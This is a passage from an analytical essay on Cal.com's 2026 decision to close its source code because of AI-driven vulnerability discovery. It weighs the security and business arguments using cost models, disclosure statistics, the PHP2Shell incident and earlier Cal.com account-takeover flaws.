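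In general, secrecy seems to add some protection if a company also tests its software, fixes flaws quickly and watches for attacks. If the company does less of this because it feels safe, secrecy could leave customers worse off.

### The copies already in circulation

Cal.com could not take back the code that people had downloaded over the previous five years, and it still publishes part of that code as Cal.diy. Attackers can search those copies in private and then try what they find on the live service. Closing the repository did not hide flaws that were in the public code in April 2026 and are still in production. Those flaws may become easier to find as models improve.

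Pumfleet mentioned that Cal.com had rewritten its authentication and data handling. Those rewrites make old copies of the code less useful to attackers, because a flaw in those parts could do the most damage.

The argument has a difficulty whether or not the rewritten code was ever public. If it was never public, attackers who read the repository were already studying an outdated version of the most sensitive parts, so public code was less of a danger than the announcement suggested. Cal.com might have been able to keep those parts private and leave the rest open. If the rewritten code was public, attackers could have copied it before April along with everything else.

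Some of the software behind the service will also stay public whatever Cal.com does. According to Slashdot's summary, Cal.com claims to be the largest project built with Next.js, an open-source framework for websites. Attackers can still look for flaws in the framework's public code, even if a private repository hides how Cal.com uses it.

Hiding the code should protect Cal.com more as the company replaces old code and adds features that outsiders have never seen. The protection was therefore probably weakest in the first months after the announcement, when Pumfleet was most worried.

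### How long the advantage might last

Falling AI prices would weaken the protection that private code gives. To use invented prices, suppose that in April 2026 an attacker could find a usable flaw in a service for $1,000 of AI work if its code was public. If we take the "5-10x" claim at face value, the same result would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with private code. Then suppose that the price of AI work keeps halving.

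| Times the price has halved | Public code | Private code, 5 times the cost | Private code, 10 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 | $500 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| 2 | $250 | $1,250 | $2,500 |
| 3 | $125 | $625 | $1,250 |
| 4 | $63 | $313 | $625 |

If closing the code multiplies the cost of an attack by *k*, then after *n* halvings an attack on the private code costs *k* × $1,000 / 2ⁿ. This falls to $1,000, the initial cost of attacking the open code, when *n* equals the base-2 logarithm of *k*, which is about 2.3 for a factor of 5 and 3.3 for a factor of 10. If prices halved every six months, that would take about 14 to 20 months. With a factor of only 1.2, which is what Hex's 20% would mean if it applied to cost, it would take about seven weeks.

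On these assumptions, closing the code gives a company more time, but even a tenfold advantage lasts only a few years if prices halve annually. Metabase (2026), which makes data-analysis software, reached a similar view without doing the arithmetic. It argued that closed-source companies avoid a lot of short-term pain, but open and closed software will end up in a similar state because AI will easily find every kind of flaw it can scan for automatically. It therefore considered Cal.com's decision understandable.

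The example leaves out many factors. The price of attacking public code also falls, so the closed service is still five or ten times as expensive to attack in every row of the table. But it loses its advantage over the level of danger that existed in April 2026. Criminals who can choose between many similar targets may still prefer the one that is cheaper to attack, so the closed service keeps its advantage against them as long as the price ratio holds.

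The ratio could change. It will shrink if models improve faster at testing from outside than at reading code, and grow if Cal.com's private code diverges further from the old copies or the company gets better at spotting intruders. Cheaper AI also doesn't reduce some obstacles for attackers, such as the risk of arrest and the work of replacing blocked accounts.

A steady halving of costs is itself a guess. In the XBOW tests, the average cost per task rose from 27 cents with GPT-5 to 67 cents with GPT-5.5, because the newer model charges more. But with spending limited to 75 cents a task, GPT-5 solved 70 of the 104 tasks in each pass, and GPT-5.5 would have solved 89. For attackers, the main change may be a higher chance of success on a fixed budget.

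Finally, the example treats the number of flaws as fixed. Falling prices also make it cheaper for Cal.com to search its own code, and it still has the source, which most attackers lack. If it fixes most of the serious flaws before outside attacks become cheap, a delay of a year or two could help its customers a lot.

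## Does public code help defenders more than attackers?

Saffron and Strix both argued that AI favours public code because more people can scan it and report what they find. Since April 2026, outsiders with AI tools have reported thousands of flaws in open-source software. But maintainers have fixed only a small share of them, so how much a company gains by publishing its code depends mostly on how fast it can fix the flaws outsiders find.

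### Scanners that disagree

In a Hacker News discussion of Strix's reply, a commenter writing for Cal.com responded to the call for more scanning. The commenter said the company already ran AI scanners on its code, alongside manual penetration tests and a bug bounty. But each scanner found different flaws, as Pumfleet had written in the announcement. The commenter added that Strix had also scanned Cal.com's code and missed many flaws that other products caught.

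That last detail suggests that Strix's agents had read the public code, which Strix did not make clear in its own post. An attacker could have used the code in the same way.

Other readers concluded the opposite. They argued that if every tool finds something new, a project should be checked with as many tools as possible, and the public will always have more of them than one company does.

Both conclusions follow from the same arithmetic. Suppose an application has 50 flaws, each scanner independently finds 40% of them, and the company fixes everything its scanners report. The first scanner leaves 60% of the flaws, the second leaves 60% of those, and after *n* scanners 50 × 0.6ⁿ are left. An attacker then uses a scanner that the company has not used and finds 40% of the remaining flaws.

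After three scanners, 21.6% of the flaws remain, or about 11, and the attacker expects to find about four. This illustrates Cal.com's complaint, since the company has fixed 39 flaws and an attacker with a fourth tool will almost certainly still find at least one. After ten scanners, the attacker expects to find 0.12 flaws, and finds none about nine times out of ten. A supporter of public code can therefore reply that three scanners were too few, and that outsiders would have supplied the other seven.

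A closed company could also pay for all ten scans, which would cost about $20,000 at the $2,000 that Saffron estimated for a full scan of Discourse. Public code adds scans that the company did not have to think of or pay for. In this example, an extra scan cuts the attacker's expected finds by 40% if the company fixes what the scan finds. Hiding the source lowered the agents' success rate by about an eighth in the tests on Android apps. On those figures, one more scan would help the defender more than secrecy would, though neither figure describes Cal.com.

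Real scanners are not independent, because they all find obvious mistakes more easily than subtle ones. Suppose instead that half of the 50 flaws are easy and half are hard, and that each scanner finds 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The average is still 40%.

| Scanners the company has used | Independent scanners: flaws left | Attacker expects to find | Overlapping scanners: flaws left | Attacker expects to find |
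|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| 1 | 30 | 12 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 4.3 | 18.9 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 14.8 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 8.7 | 0.87 |

Overlap in what scanners find weakens Cal.com's case after a few scans and its critics' case after many. Once the company has run three scanners, the attacker expects to find about two new flaws, rather than the four expected without overlap, because the company's tools have already caught most of the easy ones. After ten scanners, nearly nine flaws remain, rather than less than one, and the attacker has a better than even chance of finding at least one. Further scans of the same kind then help very little, and a better model may find the hard flaws that all ten missed.

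There is some evidence that defenders find the same flaws independently. The security firm VulnCheck examined flaws that Anthropic had found in open-source projects and later made public, and counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck also describes a case in which the firm AISLE had supplied a fix for a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. Such duplication wastes defenders' time, but it is also a reason to hurry, because an attacker may well find a flaw that two teams of defenders have found separately.

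### Whether the flaws run out

Pumfleet repeated the complaint about inconsistent tools at the Web Summit conference in Vancouver in May 2026, in a discussion with Avery Pennarun, who runs the network security company Tailscale and blogs as apenwarr. Pumfleet said, for example, that different models give different reviews of the same code change, and expected better models to keep finding more intricate attacks.

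Pennarun expected the supply of flaws to dwindle. Most software has never had a security review, Pennarun pointed out, and companies that pay for reviews tend to get one or two a year, whereas AI tools can now examine every change. Pennarun saw many of the flaws now being found as an old backlog that projects can clear if everyone starts to care about security, a condition Pennarun admitted was "a stretch".

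Neither of them offered figures, and the available ones give each some support. AI models' scores on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). A codebase that passed an AI scan in early 2025 could therefore still have had most of its flaws, which is what worries Pumfleet. But a score of 85% leaves the next model much less room to improve. The benchmark can't show which of them is right, because it contains only flaws that somebody has already found.

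Pennarun compared AI companies to arms dealers who sell to both attackers and defenders, and thought the timing was crucial. In Pennarun's view, Anthropic had given defenders a chance to repair critical software before criminals could search it for flaws by holding back Mythos Preview, even if marketing was probably part of the reason. Pumfleet replied that the model might be able to break Cal.com's code, but the company had no access to it and no good way to prepare. Pumfleet also feared that a Chinese lab would release an equivalent that anyone could download, and suggested that governments might have to even out access, much as they regulate stock markets.

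This is one of Pumfleet's better arguments. A company that can't use the best scanner can at least make its code harder for others to scan, so secrecy makes the most sense for defenders without access. But the argument fits poorly with Pumfleet's statement to ZDNet that earlier models, which Cal.com could buy like anyone else, already made open code easy to attack.

Closing the code also made it harder for Cal.com to get some of the security help available to open-source projects. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team behind the programming language PHP got access to Claude Mythos mostly through contacts at Alpha-Omega, an organisation that supports open-source security. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic also announced a fund with $35 million in credits as part of its work on securing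 open-source software. Cal.com might not have received any of this help even if it had stayed open, because these programmes favour software that much of the internet depends on, and a scheduling product is a weaker candidate than a programming language.

Pennarun predicted that the best models would become very expensive while year-old ones became very cheap, so only the makers of important infrastructure would pay for the best defence. Pennarun advised people who write small programs for themselves or their team to keep them off the public internet. Cal.com can't do that, because strangers have to be able to open its booking pages.

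### Finding flaws is now the easy part

Shortly before Cal.com's announcement, open-source maintainers noticed that AI-made security reports had improved. On 3 April, Willison (2026) quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, as saying that projects used to receive "AI slop", meaning security reports that were obviously wrong or low-quality. Kroah-Hartman said this had suddenly changed about a month earlier, and that all open-source projects were now getting AI-made reports that were good and real.

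By 8 October, Anthropic's models had scanned major open-source projects for about six months and found more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had managed to check around 6,000. By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 candidates (Anthropic, 2026).

Several of the published findings concern web applications roughly similar to Cal.com. A flaw in the publishing software Ghost let anyone without an account read anything in the database. Another, in the chat software Rocket.Chat, let an attacker skip the login and act as an administrator. Anthropic searched this code without charging the projects, which it could not have done with a private repository. These cases are better evidence for Saffron's claim that public code attracts help than anything in Saffron's own post, but an attacker with a similar model could have found the same flaws.

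OpenAI supports open-source projects through a programme called Patch the Planet. As part of it, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 and reported a critical flaw 12 days later.

On 8 October Anthropic went further and launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans open-source projects and sends them the model's results without human review. Anthropic acknowledges in *OSS Scanner* (2026) that many projects already receive more reports than they can handle, and says it built the service for those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It is therefore offering more findings to the projects that are least short of people to deal with them.

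### Checking and fixing take longer

The dashboard allows a rough comparison of the steps that come after a model flags a possible flaw.

| Step | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a candidate | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm checked it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
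| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports directly, without an outside firm's check, so the rows are not a simple sequence. For the rest, six firms reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write it up. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step, and says it lacks the capacity to report many flaws that people have already confirmed.

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they checked. If the unchecked candidates were confirmed at the same rate, they would include almost 30,000 more real flaws. That estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic sends the most serious candidates for checking first, and the confirmed total includes flaws that someone else had already reported or that maintainers may decide not to fix.

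But the sharpest drop comes after flaws are reported. Maintainers have released patches for 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. Patches take time and many of the reports are recent, but the earlier figures suggest that this explains only part of the gap. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) quoted totals of 1,596 reports and 97 patches as of 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws from that first batch, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of it after more than five months.

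Between the two dates, Anthropic sent out about 21 reports a day, and maintainers released about three patches a day. Some of those reports may be false alarms, and Anthropic may not know about every patch, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that faster checking would mainly lengthen the maintainers' queue. Anthropic's reviewers may limit how many reports it sends, but across these projects as a whole, patching seems to be the bigger constraint.

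Maintainers also have to check unfiltered reports. Daubois, who works on PHP's security team, counted 15 published flaws between 1 July and 14 October. In the same period, the team closed 106 reports, about seven for each published flaw, because they were duplicates, could not be reproduced or did not describe a vulnerability. Kroah-Hartman's optimism about report quality evidently doesn't apply to every project.

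According to Daubois, ruling out raw AI output about a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real flaw. The team uses Daybreak Red, a restricted OpenAI service for security research, to test claims and group reports that share a cause. A person still makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch. Even with the service, the team had a backlog in mid-October.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

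PHP, which runs about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known, is an example of how slow the later steps can be. On 21 October 2026, a week after Daubois's post, the PHP project released patches for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let someone without an account run code on a server. Both flaws had been in the public code for more than a decade (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*).

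The first flaw can occur when a request reaches PHP's memory limit at a particular moment. PHP can then leave incomplete data behind and later treat it as valid, which corrupts its memory. In the second, a fatal error leaves PHP pointing at memory that belonged to an earlier request, and a later request may use that memory.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives a candid history of the repair. The foundation, which pays for much of PHP's development, arranged an outside audit in 2024. A developer noticed the first signs of the memory problem while fixing one of the auditors' findings. Nobody knew how to exploit it. The security team drafted several repairs, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing software or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus and could not agree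 on a repair, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the decision process as well as a lack of resources.

On 11 August 2026, a researcher at Calif reported that the same underlying problem could be used to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security firm Wiz followed on 24 August. Fixing it then became the top priority for everyone at the foundation who worked on security. The release came 71 days after the first report.

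Both sides in the Cal.com dispute could cite this episode. Strangers with AI tools found a dangerous attack in public code and told the maintainers. Three teams found the same problem within two weeks, so their searches overlapped a good deal. Yet the foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year and does not credit that scan with the discovery, which fits Cal.com's experience of tools disagreeing.

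However, PHP's own developers had known about the memory problem for two years, so a shortage of reviewers was not the main issue. The AI-assisted researchers' main contribution was to prove how serious the memory problem was, which ended the argument about whether to fix it.

Keeping the code secret would have been of limited use here, because anyone who runs PHP needs a copy of the program, whereas people who use Cal.com's hosted service do not.

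### The time between disclosure and attack

Maintainers usually keep a serious flaw secret until the patch is ready. For PHP, the researchers and the foundation sent the fixes first to the biggest web hosts, which run a large share of the affected sites. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that such embargoes are becoming less effective, because AI agents can turn small public clues into working exploits.

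The events of that week fit the argument, without proving that AI was responsible:

- **17 October:** Someone tried to exploit the flaws on a decoy server that Amazon runs to watch attackers, four days before the release. It is unclear how they knew about them.
- **20 October, about 15:00 UTC:** The flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. According to Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, a Hacker News user leaked some information about them that day.
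- **21 October, about 02:00 UTC:** Amazon saw the first of a series of further exploits, roughly 11 hours after the numbers got out and 12 hours before the planned disclosure.
- **21 October, after the announcement:** The network company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and later millions.

Defenders had hardly any time to react. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

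Attackers also faced a bottleneck, because attempts were easy to automate but the exploits did not work reliably on differently configured servers. By 26 October, researchers at a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 exploitation requests from over 600 addresses. No successful attack on a real organisation had been publicly reported by then, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins, but on decoy servers set up to make the attack easier.

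On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. Two days later, Whittaker still thought the internet had largely avoided a wave of mass hacks, partly because the flaws were hard to exploit, but warned that defenders might be less lucky next time.

*Personal protection and open source maintenance as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery* (2026), a review on the news site anoni.net, gives year-to-date figures that also suggest attackers use only a small part of the flaws people find. Organisations had published 86,533 new records of known flaws by 25 October, compared with 48,151 in all of 2025. Over roughly the same period, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added 272 flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit, or about three for every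 thousand new records. The ratio is only a rough guide, because CISA's list includes older flaws and misses attacks that nobody has noticed. Part of the growth in records also comes from organisations cataloguing old flaws.

### Patches that nobody installs

A patch protects only the servers that install it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, said on 23 October that more than 33 million websites were still running vulnerable versions of PHP. The security firm Censys counted about 32.5 million PHP services that reported an unsafe version, and could not identify the version of another 61.3 million. These counts may be too high, because Linux distributions often add a fix to an older version without changing the version number.

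Some website owners can't get an official patch for the version they run. The flaws go back to version 5.4, but the project fixed only version 8.2 and later. People on older versions have to upgrade first, which can mean rewriting parts of a website.

EFF drew a different conclusion from the episode than Pumfleet had in April. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026), it argued that open-source projects need more money and people, and that corporations should contribute both. It did not suggest how much they should pay or through what fund.

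The PHP Foundation is small and needs more money, as Reuters reported in *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). The foundation says several people were able to work full-time on the October repair only because of its funding. But money alone would not have resolved the indecision that delayed the fix after 2024. The security team has since begun to decide by majority.

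EFF also described PHP as the work of a few volunteers, but the foundation says its paid developers do much of the security work. The difference matters for Cal.com, which had investors and paid engineers and did not depend on volunteers to fix its product.

### The limit for a company like Cal.com

Defenders of software that people install themselves are now short of time at every step after the first. A hosted service can install its patches before publishing them, so it is limited by how many flaws its engineers can check and repair.

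This changes the calculation in the scanner example. If the engineers can fix only 25 of the application's 50 flaws before an attacker arrives, three independent scanners already report more than they can fix, at 39. A fourth would add to the queue, but the attacker would still face 25 unrepaired flaws and expect to find ten of them. More public scanning would then help only by showing the engineers which flaws to fix first, whereas hiding the code might still make the attacker's search a little harder.

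Public code probably helps defenders more when a company has the staff to act on reports quickly, as Discourse seemed to when it fixed 50 flaws in one release. It can hurt a company that is already behind on fixes. Cal.com never published how many flaws its scanners had found or how long it took to fix them, so outsiders can't tell whether it was behind. Pumfleet's remark about not wanting to be a cybersecurity company suggests that Cal.com did not want to solve the problem by hiring more security staff.

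## Was security the real reason, or was it business?

Pumfleet's statement that Cal.com did not want to be a cybersecurity company was partly about money. Many readers called security an excuse and offered several theories about the real reason, mostly without evidence. Public information suggests that the company had both a real fear of attacks and a commercial interest in closing the code, but it doesn't show which mattered more.

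### What the critics said about motive

FOSS Force, It's FOSS and Discourse all criticised the decision, but they said quite different things about why Cal.com made it.

FOSS Force accepted that security was the real reason. It wrote that, "refreshingly", this was not the usual story of a company that finds open source works badly as a business and complains that people use its code without paying. Companies leaving open source usually keep their code readable under a licence that protects their investment, it added, whereas Cal.com wanted to hide its code from AI. FOSS Force objected that hiding the code would not work, and it was more cynical about Cal.diy, which it called "crippled" and described as a way for Cal.com to keep its credibility.

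Sourav Rudra's article for It's FOSS was mostly about the security argument. Rudra wondered whether AI was "the catalyst or the perfect scapegoat" only at the end, after listing the features missing from Cal.diy, and then made light of the thought.

Saffron, the most direct of the three, wrote in the Discourse post that Cal.com was not acting in bad faith but that its reasons were really about business. Saffron named three pressures. Competitors can study open code, and a well-funded one can copy it and sell a hosted version at half the price. Open-source communities object to decisions and make forks, which is exhausting to manage. Investors ask why the company is giving away what they paid for. Saffron called these pressures legitimate, and presumably knows them well from running Discourse. But Saffron was describing companies in general and gave no facts about Cal.com's rivals, community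 or board.

Tux Machines' position is unconfirmed. The site mostly collects links to articles elsewhere, and a link to a critical article would not show that its editors agreed with it.

The most direct accusation came in a developer's blog post, *Cal.com Went Closed Source and Nobody Bought the Excuse*, where Sharma (2026) wrote that the company's real problem was failing to turn enough free users into paying ones. Sharma gave no figures for this and also said Cal.com's security concerns were real.

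### The business explanations

Many commenters also suspected weak sales were the reason. On Hacker News, OsrsNeedsf2P thought Cal.com was probably "having a hard time converting people to paid plans". An open core company depends on some of its free users paying later, and AI may make that less likely. Another commenter argued that AI makes self-hosting easier, so fewer people need to pay for hosting. A third said they had copied a different company's open product and used Claude Code to remove the limits on its free version in 15 minutes, for private use.

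Cal.com was exposed to the same trick because anyone could read its enterprise code, and a licence that requires payment is hard to enforce against someone who runs the software privately. Moving the code to a private repository stops people from unlocking new versions this way, though they can still unlock old copies.

Saffron's example of a rival selling the same software at a lower price fits Cal.com less well. The AGPL already allowed competitors to host the core code, and the MIT licence on Cal.diy also lets them keep their changes secret. If Cal.com had mainly feared rival hosts, it would hardly have loosened the licence on its core code. It might still have wanted to keep rivals away from the enterprise features and future work.

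A newer theory is that Cal.com feared people would use AI to rewrite its code and escape the licence, a practice one commenter called "copyright-wash". Copyright protects a program's code but not what the program does, so someone who writes a new program with the same functions may owe the original author nothing. It is less clear whether that holds when an AI model has read the original code. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of Strix's reply suggested that a competitor could use a model to monitor the repository and copy every improvement, getting ten years of work for free.

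The MIT licence weakens this theory as well, because nobody needs to launder code that they may already use in a closed product. The theory could still explain why Cal.com hid its later work. Others on Hacker News doubted that hiding the code would help much, since a developer with an AI model could copy a scheduling product by studying the website. On that view, Cal.com's main protection is that its users don't want the trouble of switching to another product.

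Cal.com had raised $32.4 million in two rounds and was valued at $150 million in April 2022, according to Latka's *Cal.com revenue, valuation & funding*. That valuation is about 29 times its revenue in October 2024, so its investors presumably expected a lot of growth. No public evidence shows that they asked Cal.com to close the code, and some may have preferred it open. Cal.com's page about its openness, *The most public private company*, lists Joseph Jacks as a lead investor in both rounds, and he runs OSS Capital, a fund that specialises in open-source companies.

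Finally, the company may have wanted less work. A commenter on Lemmy, a discussion network, suspected that Cal.com no longer wanted to be responsible for maintaining the public repository. Saffron made a similar point about unruly communities, and Cal.com did hand the upkeep of Cal.diy to volunteers. The same commenter said only the "barest minimum" of the app had been open, which is hard to reconcile with Cal.com's own figure of 99% of the code.

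### Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis

Several critics thought the move followed a familiar pattern. *Cal.com adopts restrictive licensing model*, by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, compares it with licence changes at three other companies. Elastic, which makes search software, changed its terms in January 2021. HashiCorp, which makes server management tools, followed in August 2023, and the database company Redis in March 2024. In each case people could still read the code in some form, but cloud providers and other large companies could no longer build competing services on it without paying.

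Those changes legally restricted competitors but didn't stop attackers from reading the code. Cal.com did nearly the opposite with its core code, so it helps to compare how each approach addresses the problems Cal.com might have had.

| Possible problem | Readable code under a restrictive licence | What Cal.com did |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals host the core product | Forbids it | Allows it with Cal.diy, on easier terms than before |
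| Rivals or customers use paid features without paying | Forbids it, but private use is hard to detect | Hides new versions of those features |
| Someone has AI rewrite the code | May not prevent it | Hides new code, but old copies remain |
| Attackers read the code | Does not prevent it | Hides new code, but old copies remain |

If Cal.com had mainly wanted to stop rivals from hosting its software, it could have done what Elastic did and kept the code public under a license that restricts such hosting. Closing the code makes more sense if Cal.com wanted to keep people from reading it at all, whether to stop attackers, AI rewriting or customers unlocking paid features. The comparison therefore weakens one business explanation but not the others.

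In Sharma's view, earlier companies at least admitted that they needed to make money. Cal.com instead said it was protecting its users, which implied that companies still publishing their code were being irresponsible. That difference may explain some of the anger.

### Signs of a business motive

The contents of Cal.diy are the best evidence that money mattered. When Williams's team prepared it, they removed the commercial code, including the routing forms and analytics dashboard, which are less obviously dangerous to publish than a login system. A team thinking only about security might have sorted the code by how much damage a flaw could do, then hidden the login system and the code that handles customer data while leaving less sensitive features public. Richelsen had mentioned that option.

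This evidence has limits. Most of the missing features were already commercial, so Cal.com did not take a large free product away and start charging for it. Sharma quotes a Reddit user who thought Cal.diy was almost the same as the existing free plan. Once the company had decided to hide its whole production codebase, it also had to decide what to include in the community edition, and the old boundary between free and paid code was the easiest one to use.

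Critics also pointed out that the production code had already diverged from the public version before the announcement. Rewriting its authentication and data handling probably took months, so Cal.com may have been moving away from open development for some time before it said so. But a company worried about break-ins would also rewrite those parts first. Without knowing when the rewrites began, outsiders can't tell whether Cal.com was preparing for a commercial change or fixing security problems.

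The timing also looked suspicious. The Hacker News user pietz thought two or three weeks after the news about Mythos Preview was a short time to abandon a core principle, and suspected that Cal.com had found an excuse the public would accept, but added, "I might be very wrong here." The gap was only about a week. If the news prompted the move, Cal.com would have had to prepare Cal.diy and its documentation and record a video in that time. It also published Ahmad's guest post the day before the move and, according to Holguin, released version 6.4 together with the change.

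All of this suggests that Cal.com had decided before Anthropic announced the model, and used the news to make its case more vivid. That would be opportunistic, but the fear could still be real. Pumfleet told ZDNet that the company had seen the problem coming with earlier models, and by April it had good reason to worry.

### Cal.com's security problems before April

In January 2026, the security firm Gecko Security revealed that an attacker could take over any account on Cal.com's hosted service, including those of administrators. Underhill (2026), in *Cal.com Access Control Flaws Expose Millions of Bookings*, described the attack on the news site eSecurity Planet:

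1. The attacker created a link inviting people to join the attacker's own organisation on Cal.com.
2. The attacker signed up through that link with the victim's email address and a new password.
3. If the victim already belonged to an organisation, Cal.com could fail to notice that the address was taken. A later check searched only the attacker's organisation, so it missed the victim's account too.
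4. The sign-up then replaced the victim's password and moved the account into the attacker's organisation.

The victim got no warning, and their old password stopped working. The attacker could then reach the victim's connected calendars, access keys and booking history.

Gecko also found that some of the booking system's internal addresses did not check permissions. Anyone with an account could read or delete any booking on the platform, including attendees' names and email addresses. Cal.com fixed the flaws, and there was no public evidence that anyone had exploited them.

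On 13 January, a public record described another serious flaw, with the maximum severity score of 10. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-23478* (2026), an attacker could get into any user's account by giving Cal.com that user's email address while updating a login session. NIST, the US standards agency, classifies the mistake as a server relying on the user's software to enforce a security rule. Shodan's *Cal* lists another flaw, rated at least 9, that let an attacker skip the password check by supplying a one-time login code. Cal.com had fixed that flaw in an earlier version.

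Cal.com had reason to be frightened after discovering three ways for strangers to enter its customers' accounts. These cases also support Pumfleet's claim that the danger predated Mythos Preview. Underhill and Sharma connect Gecko's research with AI, and the detail about internal checks suggests that Gecko's researchers had read the public code. If so, Cal.com had just seen an outside AI tool do what Pumfleet later warned about.

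Sharma used the same episode against Cal.com, arguing that the code had been public and nobody in the community had found the flaws before Gecko did. That is a fair criticism of the idea that volunteers will catch everything, but it is weak evidence that Cal.com's fear was insincere. A discovery like Gecko's could easily have caused that fear.

The flaws must also have been embarrassing. In an interview on Changelog's *Founders Talk*, a speaker who appears to be Richelsen had argued that commercial open-source software was less likely to have severe flaws, because a company can afford security audits and good engineers. Closing the code means fewer outsiders can find and publish the next flaw. A commenter on Hacker News suggested that a flood of security reports, many of them false, damages an open project's reputation in a way that closed software avoids. A company that closes its code to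 protect its reputation from security problems is acting partly for business reasons.

### What Strix and Pumfleet add

Strix offered the strongest outside support for Cal.com's sincerity. It called the company's engineers responsive and said it knew "firsthand" that the decision came from a deep desire to keep users safe. Strix argued against the decision in the same post, so it had little reason to invent a defence of Cal.com's motives. Some of the flaws Strix had reported were still unfixed when Cal.com announced the move, which gave the company an immediate reason to worry.

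But Strix had worked with the engineers, and nothing suggests that it knew what the founders discussed with their investors. It also sells security testing and had a working relationship with Cal.com to protect. Its account is good evidence that people at Cal.com took security seriously, but weaker evidence of why the company decided to close its source.

One Hacker News reader gave a less charitable account of the same facts, in which Strix had found flaws faster than Cal.com could fix them, and the chief executive balked at the cost and closed the code. Strix's post doesn't say this, but the theory is one of the more plausible ones because it doesn't require a hidden motive.

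A month later, Pumfleet still gave security as the reason for closing the code. At a press conference in Vancouver, according to the transcript apenwarr published, Pumfleet said Cal.com was running six AI scanners in parallel, and relied on Hex Security's estimate that closing the code would make the product five to ten times harder to hack. That figure is probably much too high, but Pumfleet seems to have believed it, and anyone who did would have seen a strong security reason to close the code.

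### Cal.com's claims about its finances

The company answered the suspicions most directly in a Hacker News comment on Strix's post. The commenter said that Cal.com had been "extremely profitable" for five years and had grown at 300% a year as an open-source company, and that closing the code "actually hurts our business more than it benefits it". The commenter wrote as "we" and clearly spoke for Cal.com, but the available copy of the discussion leaves out user names. In the main thread, someone, possibly the same person, began a reply with "hey cofounder here". It is uncertain whether either comment came from Pumfleet, Richelsen or another member of staff.

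The claim about profit is probably wrong as stated. According to Sacra, Cal.com was only approaching its first profitable month in mid-2023, about two years after it was founded. It may have become profitable later. Sacra thinks Cal.com's costs were low for its revenue, partly because the founders paid themselves only $70,000 a year.

The claim of 300% growth holds up for one year and then looks doubtful. Latka reports revenue of $5.1 million in October 2024, a figure it says the chief executive confirmed, up from $1.6 million a year earlier. Revenue had roughly tripled, and although 300% growth strictly means quadrupling, people often use the phrase loosely. Sacra's *Calendly's 36x Edge Over Cal.com* estimates revenue at about $10 million for July 2026.

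If both figures are right, revenue nearly doubled in 21 months, growing about 47% a year. If it had kept tripling every year, it would have reached about $35 million by July 2026, or about $58 million if it had quadrupled. Sacra's number is an outside estimate and could be well off, but the true figure would have to be more than three times as high for the claim to hold.

Slower growth makes the commercial theories more believable. A company that investors valued at $150 million in 2022 would be under some pressure even if its revenue was growing by half each year. But these figures don't show a company in trouble. Latka estimates that Cal.com has about 44 employees, so revenue of $10 million comes to around $227,000 per person, and the company may well have been profitable in 2026.

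The claim that closing the code hurt the business is easier to believe. Sacra's *Cal.com alienating its developer community* explains that developers used to find Cal.com on GitHub, try it on their own servers and later bring it to an employer who needed the paid features. This was cheap marketing, and closing the production code weakened it. Several Hacker News users said they had chosen or recommended Cal.com because it was open source.

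Sacra also sees a commercial benefit, because larger companies can no longer copy the most useful parts of the product and more of them may have to buy it. Whether Cal.com gains or loses overall depends on how many customers it loses through weaker marketing and how many it gains by withholding the code, and neither number is public. Cal.com's statement may be honest but mistaken, since nobody could know the result in April.

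Pumfleet had also discussed open source in practical terms in an earlier article on Cal.com's site, warning founders not to assume that a product would succeed just because it was open source and advising them to choose open source only if it solved a problem they wanted to address. Someone with that view could give up open source when its drawbacks grew, without having been insincere about it earlier.

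### How both motives could be true

Companies usually weigh several risks at once, and AI was increasing more than one of the risks of staying open source. But much of the debate assumed that Cal.com had only one real reason for closing its code.

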